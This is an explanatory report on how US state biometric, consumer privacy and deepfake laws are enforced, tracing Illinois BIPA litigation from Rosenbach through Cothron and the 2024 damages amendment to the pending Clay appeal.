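# What state privacy, biometric and deepfake laws taught about enforcing rules on fast-moving technology

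## The state laws and the ways they are enforced

Since 2008, American states have passed laws on technologies that record, trade in or imitate people's personal traits. Biometric laws govern measurements of the body, such as fingerprints and face scans. The best known is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). Consumer privacy laws, beginning with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), govern nearly every kind of personal data. Deepfake laws, which date from 2019, govern video, images or audio that software has made or altered so that it falsely appears to record a real person.

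The laws differ as much in how they are enforced as in what they forbid. In Illinois, a person whose fingerprint a company took without consent can sue the company. California's privacy law lets people sue only over some data breaches, and two public bodies enforce the rest. The first deepfake laws in Virginia and Texas were criminal laws. States have since begun to regulate the safety of the most capable AI models, and their legislatures have to choose among the same enforcement methods.

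### The Illinois biometric law

BIPA grew out of the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers at grocery chains and petrol stations pay with a fingerprint. On 30 May 2008 the bill's House sponsor, Kathy Ryg, told colleagues that the company ran the largest fingerprint system in Illinois, that it had stopped its verification service in March, and that a California bankruptcy court had approved the sale of its database. Ryg said in the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) that thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were "wondering what will become of their biometric and financial data". Nobody spoke against the bill, and the House passed it by 113 votes to none.

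Illinois legislators worried that a stolen fingerprint is worse than a stolen social security number. A person can get a new number, but biometrics are unique to the body, so someone whose data leaks "has no recourse", according to the findings that open the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). The bill as introduced named Pay By Touch in those findings, but the enacted version refers only to "finger-scan technologies".

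The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry, and any information derived from them that is used to identify someone. It excludes photographs, and it exempts government bodies, their contractors and many financial institutions. The legislature only set up a 27-member committee to study government use of biometrics, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 095-0994* required to report before January 2009. The act applies to everyone else in the private sector, whatever their size. The ACLU of Illinois, the civil liberties group that led the campaign for the law, has opposed a later bill that would have limited it to those with more than five employees.

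Section 15 of the act sets out five duties for a company that holds or wants biometric data:

1. It must publish a written policy on how long it keeps the data, and must destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first.
2. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. An electronic signature counts, and an employer may make the release a condition of the job.
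3. It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
4. It may not disclose the data unless the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
5. It must protect the data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information.

Under Section 20, "any person aggrieved" by a violation may sue. A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is larger, and may also obtain lawyers' fees and a court order against the company. The act creates no agency and gives companies no grace period to correct violations. The original text also did not specify how many violations a company commits when the same worker scans the same finger every morning. Sidley's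 *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts that a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for such repeated scans.

### The California privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) grew out of a ballot initiative that would have bypassed the legislature. The property developer Alastair Mactaggart backed the initiative in 2018, and its campaign, Californians for Consumer Privacy, says more than 629,000 voters signed petitions for it. Lawmakers then made a deal in which they passed their own privacy bill on 28 June, the governor signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative, according to Recording Law's *What Is CCPA?*. The CCPA took effect in January 2020. That November voters approved Proposition 24, which expanded residents' rights from 2023 and created an agency to enforce them.

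California residents can now ask a business what personal data it holds about them and who receives it, have the data corrected or deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. They can also restrict the use of sensitive data, such as health records or precise location, and a business may not treat them worse for using these rights. A browser setting called Global Privacy Control automatically sends the request to stop selling or sharing data to every site the user visits, and covered businesses must honour it.

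Illinois's BIPA forbids collection until the person agrees, whereas California's CCPA generally permits collection and sale until the person objects. The CCPA's main exception is for children, whose data a business may sell only with prior permission. A parent must give that permission for children under 13, while children aged 13 to 15 can give it themselves.

The CCPA also leaves small firms alone. It applies to a for-profit company doing business in California if the company meets any one of three tests, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* give as follows:

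- gross annual revenue of at least $26.625 million;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of at least 100,000 residents or households;
- earning at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal data.

Two public bodies enforce the act: the attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which Proposition 24 created and which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues in the name of the people of California. CalPrivacy, which is governed by a five-member board, writes the detailed rules, audits businesses, investigates complaints and imposes fines in its own proceedings without first going to court. CalPrivacy's *Laws and regulations* also lists the Delete Act among the agency's duties. That act governs data brokers, which are companies that sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct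 relationship.

The amounts are the same by either route. Since January 2025 the maximum has been $2,663 for each violation (Orrick, 2024), and $7,988 for each one that is intentional or involves children's data. Both figures change every two years with consumer prices, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027. The code still lists the original $2,500 and $7,500 (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Civil Code § 1798.155*), so accounts of the law differ on the amounts.

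Individuals may sue only if thieves take certain unencrypted personal data because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. They can seek their actual loss or statutory damages of up to $799 each, but must first give the business written notice and 30 days to fix the fault. Only the two public bodies may act on any other violation, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*.

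### Two kinds of deepfake law

Legislatures have treated sexual and political deepfakes as two separate problems. A fake sexual image injures the person it depicts whenever it circulates, while a fake political recording may mislead voters and does most of its damage just before a vote. Of the first four statutes, all from 2019, two address sexual deepfakes and two address political ones.

Virginia acted first, in March, by extending its criminal law against spreading real sexual images without consent to cover falsely created ones. Prosecutors must prove malice and an intent to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" the person depicted. Law360's *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes* (2019) said that a criminal law probably needs such a test but that victims might find it hard to meet. California followed that October with a civil law, AB 602. According to a summary by the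 legal publisher LexisNexis, it lets the victim of a sexual deepfake sue for a court order, specified damages and lawyers' fees.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) was the first election deepfake law. It makes it an offence to create a deepfake video and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law covers video but not audio, and it seems not to reach someone who only shares another person's fake, because the offence requires both creating the video and causing its publication.

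California's election law, AB 730, reaches further in both respects. It applies to the distribution of deceptive audio as well as video of a candidate, and its window is 60 days. The blog Internet & Technology Law notes that its remedies are civil, although Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019) had counted the bill among measures to "criminalize" deepfakes. Free-speech advocates criticised both California acts from the start. Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) pointed out that the election law was set to expire in January 2023, while AB 602 had no expiry date.

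By January 2026, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political communications and 46 had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 - Present*. Most of the election laws exempt material that carries a label disclosing the manipulation, which makes sense if the harm lies in deceiving the viewer. A label does much less to protect the subject of a fake sexual image, who suffers even when everybody knows it is fake. Congress addressed sexual deepfakes in 2025 with the Take It Down Act.

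### The tools of enforcement

A legislature must decide who can enforce a law as well as what the law forbids. A private right of action lets people sue a company that has violated their rights. Because one person's claim is often too small to justify hiring a lawyer, these suits are usually class actions, single lawsuits on behalf of many people with the same claim. EPIC, an advocacy group that favours private suits, argues that online data collection is too vast for one public body to police and that users are best placed to notice a problem with a service.

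The usual alternative is to rely on the attorney general, who can investigate and sue on the public's behalf but has many other laws to enforce. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, for instance. A specialised agency such as CalPrivacy costs more to set up, but its staff work on one subject and can write rules as well as apply them. Deepfake laws like those in Virginia and Texas depend on criminal prosecutors. A state can combine several of these approaches. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws. All 19 let the attorney general enforce them, and only California also allows some private suits.

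Statutory damages are a sum, fixed by law for each violation, that the violator owes the victim even without proof of financial loss. They suit privacy cases because someone whose face a company secretly scanned has seldom lost money that a court could measure. A civil penalty goes to the government instead. The amount owed under either depends on what the law counts as one violation. A court can usually also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

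Finally, the legislature may grant a cure period, a set time in which a company can fix a violation and avoid a penalty. California's attorney general originally had to give every business 30 days' notice before suing, but that rule has expired and the office now decides whether to give notice. Connecticut's 60-day cure period lapsed at the end of 2024, while the one in Texas's general privacy law is mandatory and has no end date. IAPP says some violations may be difficult or impossible to cure.

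### When a violation pays

A simple formula shows how these choices work together. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that it will suffer a sanction, and S the size of that sanction. The product p × S is the expected penalty. A company that cares only about money, and treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $10, will break the rule when

G > p × S.

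The chance p is the product of three probabilities: that someone discovers the violation, that someone with the power to act takes it up, and that the case succeeds.

Suppose a warehouse owner in Illinois has 400 workers clock in by fingerprint and saves $30,000 (G) by skipping the written notices and releases. If every worker could recover $1,000, the total penalty, S, would be $400,000. If half of such violations come to light, one in five of those leads to a case, and half the cases succeed, then the probability of a penalty, p, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. The expected penalty is therefore $20,000, which is less than the owner saves by breaking the law. The two amounts are equal when p is 7.5%, which is G divided by S. If the legislature lets more people sue, so that two in five discovered violations lead to a case, p rises to 10% and the expected penalty to $40,000, and the owner does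 better to comply. Doubling the damages instead would have the same effect in this calculation.

A mandatory cure period reduces the sanction, S. If the owner can fix a fault within 30 days of a warning letter, S falls to zero no matter how likely the letter is, so the cheapest plan is to wait for the letter.

The formula omits reputation, which probably matters more to a household brand than to a data broker few people have heard of. It also omits legal costs, which a company bears even when it wins, and court orders, which may force it to redesign or withdraw a product at a cost greater than any fine. The formula assumes that the company knows p, but nobody does under a new law. EPIC bases its case for private suits on the company's own guess at p, arguing that businesses may ignore a law because they think a fine is unlikely.

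Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. If a company that obeys the law still has a chance q of receiving the same sanction, obeying only lowers its risk from p to q, and breaking the law is profitable when G > (p − q) × S. In the warehouse example, with p at 10% and q at 3%, the right-hand side is $28,000. This is less than the $30,000 saved, so the owner is again better off breaking the law. Stricter enforcement therefore deters violations only to the extent that regulators can tell violators from companies that obey.

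| Law | Year passed | Main duty | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | 2008 | Notice and written consent before collecting biometric data; no sale | The person affected | $1,000 (negligent) or $5,000 (reckless or intentional), or actual loss if greater; injunction |
| California CCPA | 2018 | Disclose, correct, delete or stop selling personal data on request | Attorney general and CalPrivacy; victims of some data breaches | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving children; up to $799 per breach victim, or actual loss; injunction |
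| Virginia HB 2678 | 2019 | No malicious spreading of fake sexual images | Prosecutors | Criminal penalty |
| Texas SB 751 | 2019 | No deceptive election video within 30 days of a vote | Prosecutors | Criminal penalty |
| California AB 602 | 2019 | No distribution of sexual deepfakes without consent | The person depicted | Damages, lawyers' fees, injunction |
| California AB 730 | 2019 | No deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of a vote | The candidate depicted | Civil remedies |

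## How a lawsuit under the Illinois biometric law works

No agency enforces BIPA, so companies that ignore it face only lawsuits. Most of these lawsuits come from workers who scan a finger or a hand to clock in. One of them, Gonzalez, sued the food manufacturer Richelieu Foods, and the case followed the usual course from complaint to settlement.

### The complaint

According to Orrick, Gonzalez alleged that Richelieu had collected finger scans without informed written consent, had no public schedule for keeping and destroying them, and had passed them to its timekeeping vendor without consent. Workers at other companies make similar allegations. The privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project lists 182 suits in its *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker*, almost all of them class actions over missing notices, missing releases and unpublished policies.

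Such claims are fairly easy to prove because they depend on whether the employer holds a release that the worker signed before the first scan. The worker need not find out where the scan went or who has seen it. Richelieu replied that it had kept consent forms and compliance policies since 2020. But people have five years to sue under BIPA, as Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024) explains, so workers could still sue over several earlier years that the forms did not cover.

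In *Gonzalez v. Richelieu Foods, Inc* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Gonzalez sued on behalf of all Richelieu's Illinois workers, including agency staff, who had used the finger-scan clock since June 2015 without first signing a release. The class excludes union members, probably because federal labour law can require them to pursue such claims through their union.

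### The motion to dismiss and the meaning of "aggrieved"

The employer can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before either side gathers evidence. The judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they amount to a valid legal claim. BIPA lets "any person aggrieved" sue, and companies used to argue that people were not aggrieved unless someone had stolen or misused their data. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019).

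The case began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and he had to scan his thumb at the park to collect it. When she asked for the paperwork, he told her the park did "it all by fingerprint now". She sued on his behalf. Six Flags replied that Alexander had suffered no actual injury, and an Illinois appeals court agreed that a "technical" violation alone did not make a person aggrieved.

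All seven justices of the state's highest court disagreed. BIPA does not define "aggrieved". The justices reasoned that the legislature knew how to require actual damage, because Illinois's consumer fraud law does so expressly. The state's AIDS confidentiality law, like BIPA, lets anyone "aggrieved" sue, and people suing under it need not prove damage. The court had also held in 1913 that a person is aggrieved when someone invades his or her legal right, and the justices presumed that legislators knew this when they chose the word in 2008.

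The justices then explained that the act protects a person's control over their biometric data, including the power to refuse to provide it. A company that takes a fingerprint without asking removes that power, whatever it does with the print afterwards, and the court called this injury "real and significant."

Finally, the court argued that because only private suits enforce BIPA, the law could not prevent the harm legislators feared if people had to wait for a measurable loss before suing. Liability without proof of loss, it said, gives companies "the strongest possible incentive" to obey. The court added that compliance "should not be difficult" and would probably cost little compared with the harm it prevents. That may well be true of a consent form, but the court had no evidence on cost, since the case had not got beyond the complaint.

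*Rosenbach* raised the expected penalty for a violation by making it more likely that a lawyer would take up the case and that the case would succeed. Filings rose steeply that year.

Companies still file motions to dismiss on other grounds, such as the act's exemptions. In one case, a woman alleged that Nuance Communications had made a voiceprint of her when she phoned her financial adviser. A federal court dismissed her claim, reasoning that Nuance fell under the exemption for financial institutions because verifying people's identities is a financial activity. She appealed, and the appeals court heard argument in October 2025, according to National Law Review's *2025 Year-In-Review* (2025). Judges had granted motions to dismiss in 35 of the 182 suits on the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's list, but in 27 of those 35 the plaintiff could file again.

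### Why some claims go back to state court

A federal law lets a company move a large class action from state court to federal court. The claims must exceed $5 million in total, the class must have at least 100 members, and at least one member must come from a different state than a defendant. Companies often prefer federal court. Federal courts apply somewhat stricter rules to class actions, and many lawyers think they are friendlier to business, according to Franczek's *Seventh Circuit Says Employers Can Be Sued in Federal Court*.

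A federal court, however, can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which under Article III of the US Constitution requires, among other things, a concrete injury. *Rosenbach* settled what Illinois law requires but did not change the federal rule. The two sides therefore reverse their usual roles, with the company arguing that the plaintiff suffered a real injury and the plaintiff, who would rather be in state court, questioning it.

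Christine Bryant worked at an Illinois call centre whose vending machines took no cash, and at orientation her employer told her to scan a fingerprint to open an account. She sued Compass Group, which owned the machines, in state court under the state's biometric law. Compass moved the case to federal court, and Bryant asked that court to send it back.

In *Christine Bryant v. Compass Group U.S.A., Inc* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that Bryant had standing to sue over the missing consent form but not over the missing policy on destroying data. Without the form, Compass had withheld information she needed to decide whether to use the machines or bring her own lunch, and the court compared taking her fingerprint to a trespass. A company's duty to publish a policy on destroying data is owed to the public in general, and Bryant could point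 to no harm of her own from its absence.

The same court later held, in a 2020 case that the National Law Review describes, that a worker did have standing to sue a former employer for keeping her biometric data after she left, because the unlawful retention affected her personally. Plaintiffs' lawyers also learned to write complaints that would stay in state court. In *Thornley v Clearview AI* (2021), a Seventh Circuit case against a face-search company, the plaintiff dropped an earlier, broader action and sued again only over the ban on profiting from biometric data. She described her claim as a "bare procedural violation", and the court sent the case back to state court.

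The US Supreme Court took up the same question under a federal credit-reporting law in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names when it marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that these 1,853 people could sue over the errors, but that the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company, could not. Under the ruling, neither the violation of a right created by Congress nor the risk of future harm is enough by itself to give people standing to claim damages in federal court.

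*TransUnion* did not change how the Seventh Circuit had divided BIPA claims. In *Kashkeesh v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), two former Uber drivers sued over software that checked their faces before they could start work. Microsoft argued that *TransUnion* had undermined *Bryant*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois disagreed. It returned the claims about the unpublished policy and about profiting from the data to state court and kept the rest, splitting the lawsuit between two courts.

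Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated something like this in his *TransUnion* dissent, quoted in Montgomery McCracken's *What's It to You?*. He warned that the company's win might be "a pyrrhic victory" because state courts could become the only place for such suits, leaving defendants unable to move them to federal court. Illinois courts have looser standing rules, so the federal test mostly determines where a BIPA claim goes ahead rather than whether it does.

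### Class certification, settlement and payment

Before one person can win money for a whole class, a judge must certify the class. The judge must find, among other things, that it has many members and that their claims are similar enough to decide together. Time-clock cases fit this test well because the workers all used the same machine and none of them signed the consent form. Judges often certify a class only as part of a settlement, as happened with Richelieu's workers, but in 2025 Illinois judges also certified some classes over the defendant's objection.

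Bloomberg Law studied more than 100 settlements since 2019 and found that the median workplace class had about 777 people. With one award per person, a class of that size could claim $777,000 for negligence or nearly $3.9 million for recklessness. Few employers have risked a trial, and by April 2024 only one BIPA case had reached a verdict. Companies often ask their insurers to pay for the defence and the settlement, and the insurers often go to court to avoid paying.

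Once the two sides agree on a sum, the judge gives preliminary approval and an administrator writes to the class members, who may claim a share, object or opt out. The judge then decides whether to give final approval. Richelieu denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $876,750. Nearly 30% of its workers claimed a share and nobody objected, according to the plaintiff's memorandum in *Gonzalez v. Richelieu Foods, Inc* (2022). That case was fairly quick. But when a worker sued the petrol station chain Speedway in 2017, the judge did not approve the settlement until October 2025, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). The $12.1 million settlement covered nearly 7,700 current and former employees, according to Bott (2025), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $12M Speedway BIPA Deal*.

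The lawyers' fees come out of the settlement fund. In 2021 a sports entertainment chain agreed to pay its former employees about $2.6 million, of which the lawyers received roughly $865,000, or a third. The administrator received $22,000 and expenses came to nearly $35,000, according to the law firm Orrick, leaving about 65% of the fund for the employees. The textile rental company Superior Health Linens paid $790,000 over handprint scans of 789 workers, or about $1,000 per worker. After fees and costs, each worker was due about $620, according to Willkie, another law firm.

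Each person's payment also depends on how many others file claims. Bryant's suit against Compass ended in 2022 with a $6.8 million fund and notices to 55,309 people, of whom 16.97% responded, according to Willkie (2022). Before fees, the fund came to about $720 for each of the roughly 9,400 people who claimed, compared with about $123 each if everyone had. Compass could not take back unclaimed money, so the low response raised payments to those who filed, while everyone else received nothing. *Bryant v. Compass* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2022) records that no class member objected and one opted out.

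Workers tend to get larger settlements per person than consumers. Bloomberg Law found a median settlement of $900 per class member in workplace cases and $207 in non-workplace cases, which had a median class size of about 63,450. These figures appear to be the whole fund divided by the size of the class, so they overstate what each member would receive if everyone claimed. The gap can be far wider in individual cases. The photo service Shutterfly settled for $6.75 million with a class of 950,000, or about $7 per member.

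### Arbitration

A company may be able to avoid a class action if its workers or customers have signed a contract with an arbitration clause. Such a clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually requires each person to bring a separate case. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000, so the company might expect very few claims.

Lawyers for workers and consumers responded with mass arbitration. They recruit people, often through online advertising, and bring thousands of nearly identical claims against one company at once. The company typically owes the arbitration body a fee for every claim, whether or not the claim has merit. If the fee were $1,500, 4,000 claims would cost the company $6 million before an arbitrator had decided anything. If each claim were worth $1,000, paying them all in full would cost only $4 million, so the company has good reason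 to settle early.

This account of companies' motives comes mainly from the National Law Review article by Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that defends them. The firm says the fees often run into millions of dollars and that the aim is to force companies to settle even flawed claims. It calls BIPA "a staple" of mass arbitration in 2025 but gives no count. Its complaint about fees is reasonable where the claims are weak, but companies usually write the arbitration clauses themselves, largely to avoid class actions.

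### Who sues and whom they sue

Two studies have tried to count BIPA cases by type. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examines 909 federal cases from a commercial database of court records, all filed between January 2015 and September 2024. For each case, reviewers recorded the kind of biometric data, the industry, and whether the plaintiff was a worker or a consumer. All four authors work for Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm. They name no funder and state that their views are not necessarily those of the firm's clients.

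Workers brought 58% of these cases and consumers 42%. Most of the workers' cases involved fingerprints (83%), and most of the consumers' cases involved face scans (84%). Manufacturing and retail together accounted for 44% of the total. The manufacturing figure can mislead, because 100 of the sector's 240 cases concerned makers of computer equipment, and most of those were suits against suppliers of biometric technology. The other 140 were spread across 49 kinds of manufacturing, from baked goods to aircraft parts.

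For *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (2023), Harger searched a different legal database in November 2022 and found 296 federal and 381 state cases. She concluded that 88% of the filings were disputes over workplace timekeeping. Harger is an economist at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that is funded by technology companies and opposes copying the Illinois law elsewhere.

That figure is probably too high. Harger calculated it before removing duplicates, such as cases that had moved from state to federal court. After removing them, she still had 121 consumer cases, or 18% of the original 677, so timekeeping cases cannot have made up more than about 82%. Her count is still valuable because it includes state courts. She found that most timekeeping cases stay there, since the employer and its workers are often all from Illinois. Fensom and colleagues left out state cases for lack of systematic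 records, so their 58% almost certainly understates the workers' share.

| Count | Cases | Share involving workers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fensom and colleagues | 909 federal cases, 2015–2024 | 58% | No state cases |
| Harger | 677 federal and state filings to late 2022 | 88% as stated; at most about 82% | Counts some cases twice |
| Bloomberg Law | More than 100 settlements since 2019 | 78% | Omits cases that did not settle |
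| Surveillance Technology Oversight Project | 182 suits | At least 55% | Covers only a fraction of filings |

Workers are the majority in all four counts. None of the counts covers arbitration or can show how many employers broke the law without being sued.

### The dispute over who benefits

Harger argues that BIPA's main beneficiaries are lawyers. In eight consumer settlements, law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individuals received an average of $506. Four firms made more than $30 million each. She adds that people suing don't have to show harm, so the law may do little for the security that legislators wanted.

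The comparison is a poor guide to typical cases. All eight settlements involved consumers, although most plaintiffs are workers, and the Facebook settlement alone made up $650 million of the roughly $900 million total. The comparison also sets a whole firm's income against one person's payment. In Harger's own data, the agreements capped lawyers' fees at 30% of the fund on average, and at 20% in the Facebook case, so although the fees were large, the class as a whole was still due most of the money.

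The objection that BIPA falls on ordinary employers has more support. Legislators in 2008 had in mind a payments company selling its customers' fingerprints, but the typical defendant has been a business that bought a biometric time clock and neglected the required paperwork. Workers at such businesses had seldom lost money, and some may have gained from a more accurate record of their hours. Harger found that 40% of suits were against Illinois-based companies.

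Defenders of these suits can reply that workers have the least power to refuse a scan. A new employee told to use a fingerprint clock is unlikely to argue, while a shopper can decline to try on glasses through a phone camera and lose very little. Fensom and colleagues similarly note that consumers can choose case by case while workers' options "may be more limited", and they suggest that this may be why more workers sue.

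BIPA gives workers only a little protection, because those who refuse to sign the release can still end up without a job. This also makes the act easier on employers than critics suggest, since a company can keep its fingerprint clock if it hands out the form and publishes a policy.

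## How damages are counted and how the number of lawsuits responded

BIPA sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, so the amount an employer owes depends on how violations are counted. A worwho clocks in by fingerprint might suffer one violation, at the first scan without a release, or a new one at every scan. The difference can change what the employer owes by a factor of several thousand. The Illinois Supreme Court, the state legislature and a federal appeals court all addressed this question between February 2023 and April 2026.

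### One employer, counted both ways

Suppose the 400 warehouse workers in the earlier example, who never signed a release, each work 250 days a year and scan a finger four times a day, at the start and end of the shift and on either side of a meal break. Each worker then makes 1,000 scans a year, and together they make 400,000. Suppose also that all 400 stay for five years, the longest period a BIPA suit can cover.

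| Way of counting | Number of awards | At $1,000 (negligent) | At $5,000 (reckless or intentional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per worker | 400 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| One per scan, one year | 400,000 | $400 million | $2 billion |
| One per scan, five years | 2,000,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Even these figures may be too low, because many time clocks send each scan to an outside vendor. Doing so without consent can breach BIPA's separate ban on disclosing biometric data, so each scan could produce two violations.

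With one award per worker, this owner gained by breaking the law as long as the chance of a penalty stayed below a break-even point of 7.5%. A $2 billion penalty lowers the break-even point to 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000, but no warehouse can pay that much. If the business is worth $5 million, the owner can lose no more than that, and the break-even point is 0.6%. A penalty above $5 million does not deter this owner any further, although it may frighten the owner into a larger settlement.

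Per-scan counting also makes small lapses expensive. One Illinois judge imagined an employer with 100 workers that collects releases from 95 of them before turning on a biometric time clock and from the other five a week later. Those five workers would make about 100 scans that week. At $1,000 per scan, the employer would owe about $100,000, compared with $5,000 if the court counted one violation per worker.

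### Five years to sue

The number of scans that count depends on how far back a lawsuit can go. The state's highest court considered that limit in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc.* (2023), a suit by former employees over the company's fingerprint scanning. A lower appeals court had allowed five years for claims about missing policies, missing consent and poor security, but one year for claims about selling or disclosing the data.

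On 2 February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously ruled that plaintiffs have five years to bring any BIPA claim. Many companies and insurers had hoped for a one-year limit on all claims, according to Wilson Elser's *Illinois Supreme Court holds five year statute of limitations applies*. In the warehouse example, a one-year limit would have cut the countable scans from two million to 400,000.

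### A violation at every scan

Fifteen days later the same court decided *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle. Shortly after she joined in 2004, the company began requiring her to scan her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and work computer. She said it did not ask for her consent until 2018, a decade after BIPA took effect.

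The dispute was at first about time limits. White Castle argued that it could have violated the act only once, at the first scan after the act took effect in 2008, so Cothron had sued years too late. Cothron replied that every scan started a new claim. The Seventh Circuit found both readings reasonable and asked the state's highest court to choose between them.

The justices sided with Cothron by four votes to three. BIPA forbids a company to "collect" or "capture" a fingerprint without consent, and the majority reasoned that a scanner has to capture the print again each time to compare it with the stored copy. White Castle also weakened its own case by calling a 2008 scan the only possible violation. The company had first stored Cothron's print before the act existed, so that scan was already a routine check, and if it was a collection, later checks were too.

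Justice Overstreet, writing for the three dissenters, argued that a company obtains a fingerprint only once and then compares later scans with it, so the worker loses control of it only once. He also objected that workers would gain by delaying their lawsuits while the scans added up. A company that deliberately sold someone's fingerprint to a stranger would owe $5,000, he added, while an employer with a harmless time clock could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much.

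The majority worried instead that if only the first scan counted, a company that had already broken the law would have little reason to start obeying it. Overstreet answered that a court can order the company to stop and that the company would still owe money for each new employee. His answer works fairly well for a restaurant chain with high staff turnover, but less well for an employer whose staff rarely change, because after the first day only a court order would give that employer a reason to stop.

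White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion. It contrasted this with $9.5 million if each worker received one $1,000 award, or between $19 million and $95 million if each could recover once for collection and once for disclosure. The company had reason to present a large number because it wanted the court to find the result absurd. Still, $17 billion is equivalent to about 1,790 negligent violations per worker. If each scan breaks two rules, that is about 900 scans, or three years of use at the rate Overstreet assumed for Cothron.

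The majority replied that courts must follow clear wording even when the consequences are harsh. But under BIPA a winning plaintiff "may" recover the listed sums, so it seemed to the majority that judges could award less. It also found nothing in the act to suggest that legislators wanted to ruin businesses, and it asked the legislature to "make clear its intent regarding the assessment of damages".

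In July 2023 the court refused to rehear the case. Overstreet complained that the majority had given trial judges no standard for deciding which companies should pay nothing and which should pay ruinous sums. Judges had reduced damages under other laws. In 2001 a federal court in Texas applied a federal law on unsolicited calls and faxes that set damages at $500 per violation, but cut the award to seven cents per violation because the total would have passed $2.34 billion, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA rulings highlight safety valve for defendants* (2023). Such discretion protects companies from ruinous damages, but it leaves them with little idea of what a violation will cost.

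### The BNSF verdict

In October 2022, before *Cothron*, a jury found that the freight railway BNSF had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in a class suing over fingerprint scans. The judge multiplied that number by $5,000 and entered judgment for $228 million. The drivers' lawyers asked the judge to count 136,800 violations instead, three per driver, which would have tripled the total to $684 million.

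*Cothron* let plaintiffs count more violations, but it also helped BNSF by treating damages as discretionary. *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023) reported that Judge Kennelly left the finding of liability in place and ordered a new trial only on whether BNSF should pay damages and how much. BNSF avoided that trial by settling with the drivers for $75 million. The settlement was about a third of the original judgment, or about $1,645 per driver before lawyers' fees.

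### The 2024 amendment

The legislature acted on the court's invitation, and the governor signed an amendment on 2 August 2024 that took effect the same day. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits "a single violation", for which that person can receive "at most, one recovery". Another clause sets the same limit for repeated disclosure. The amendment did not change the $1,000 and $5,000 figures or the duties.

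For the warehouse, the maximum for negligent collection fell from $2 billion back to $400,000. Because collection and disclosure have separate clauses, workers can argue for one award under each, which would raise the maximum to $800,000. Defence lawyers read the cap as a single award per person. An employer that replaced its fingerprint clock with a face scanner and again failed to obtain consent would presumably commit a new violation, since both the data and the method would differ.

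Legislators did not say whether the cap applied to lawsuits already filed. In November 2024, two federal judges in Chicago reached opposite conclusions within days of each other. In *Gregg v. Central Transport*, Judge Bucklo held that the amendment clarified what BIPA had always meant and therefore covered old cases. In *Schwartz v. Supply Network*, Judge Alexakis held that it changed the law and covered only later conduct. She found nothing in the text to show that the amendment was only a clarification, and she gave little weight to statements by a few lawmakers, according to McGuireWoods (2024).

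Most judges who considered the question agreed with Alexakis. Bucklo changed sides in March 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question*.

### Clay and the pending cases

The Seventh Circuit took up three of these cases together. In one, truck driver Reginald Clay said that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. At $5,000 per scan, he alone could claim $7.5 million, compared with $5,000 under the cap. At the February 2026 hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

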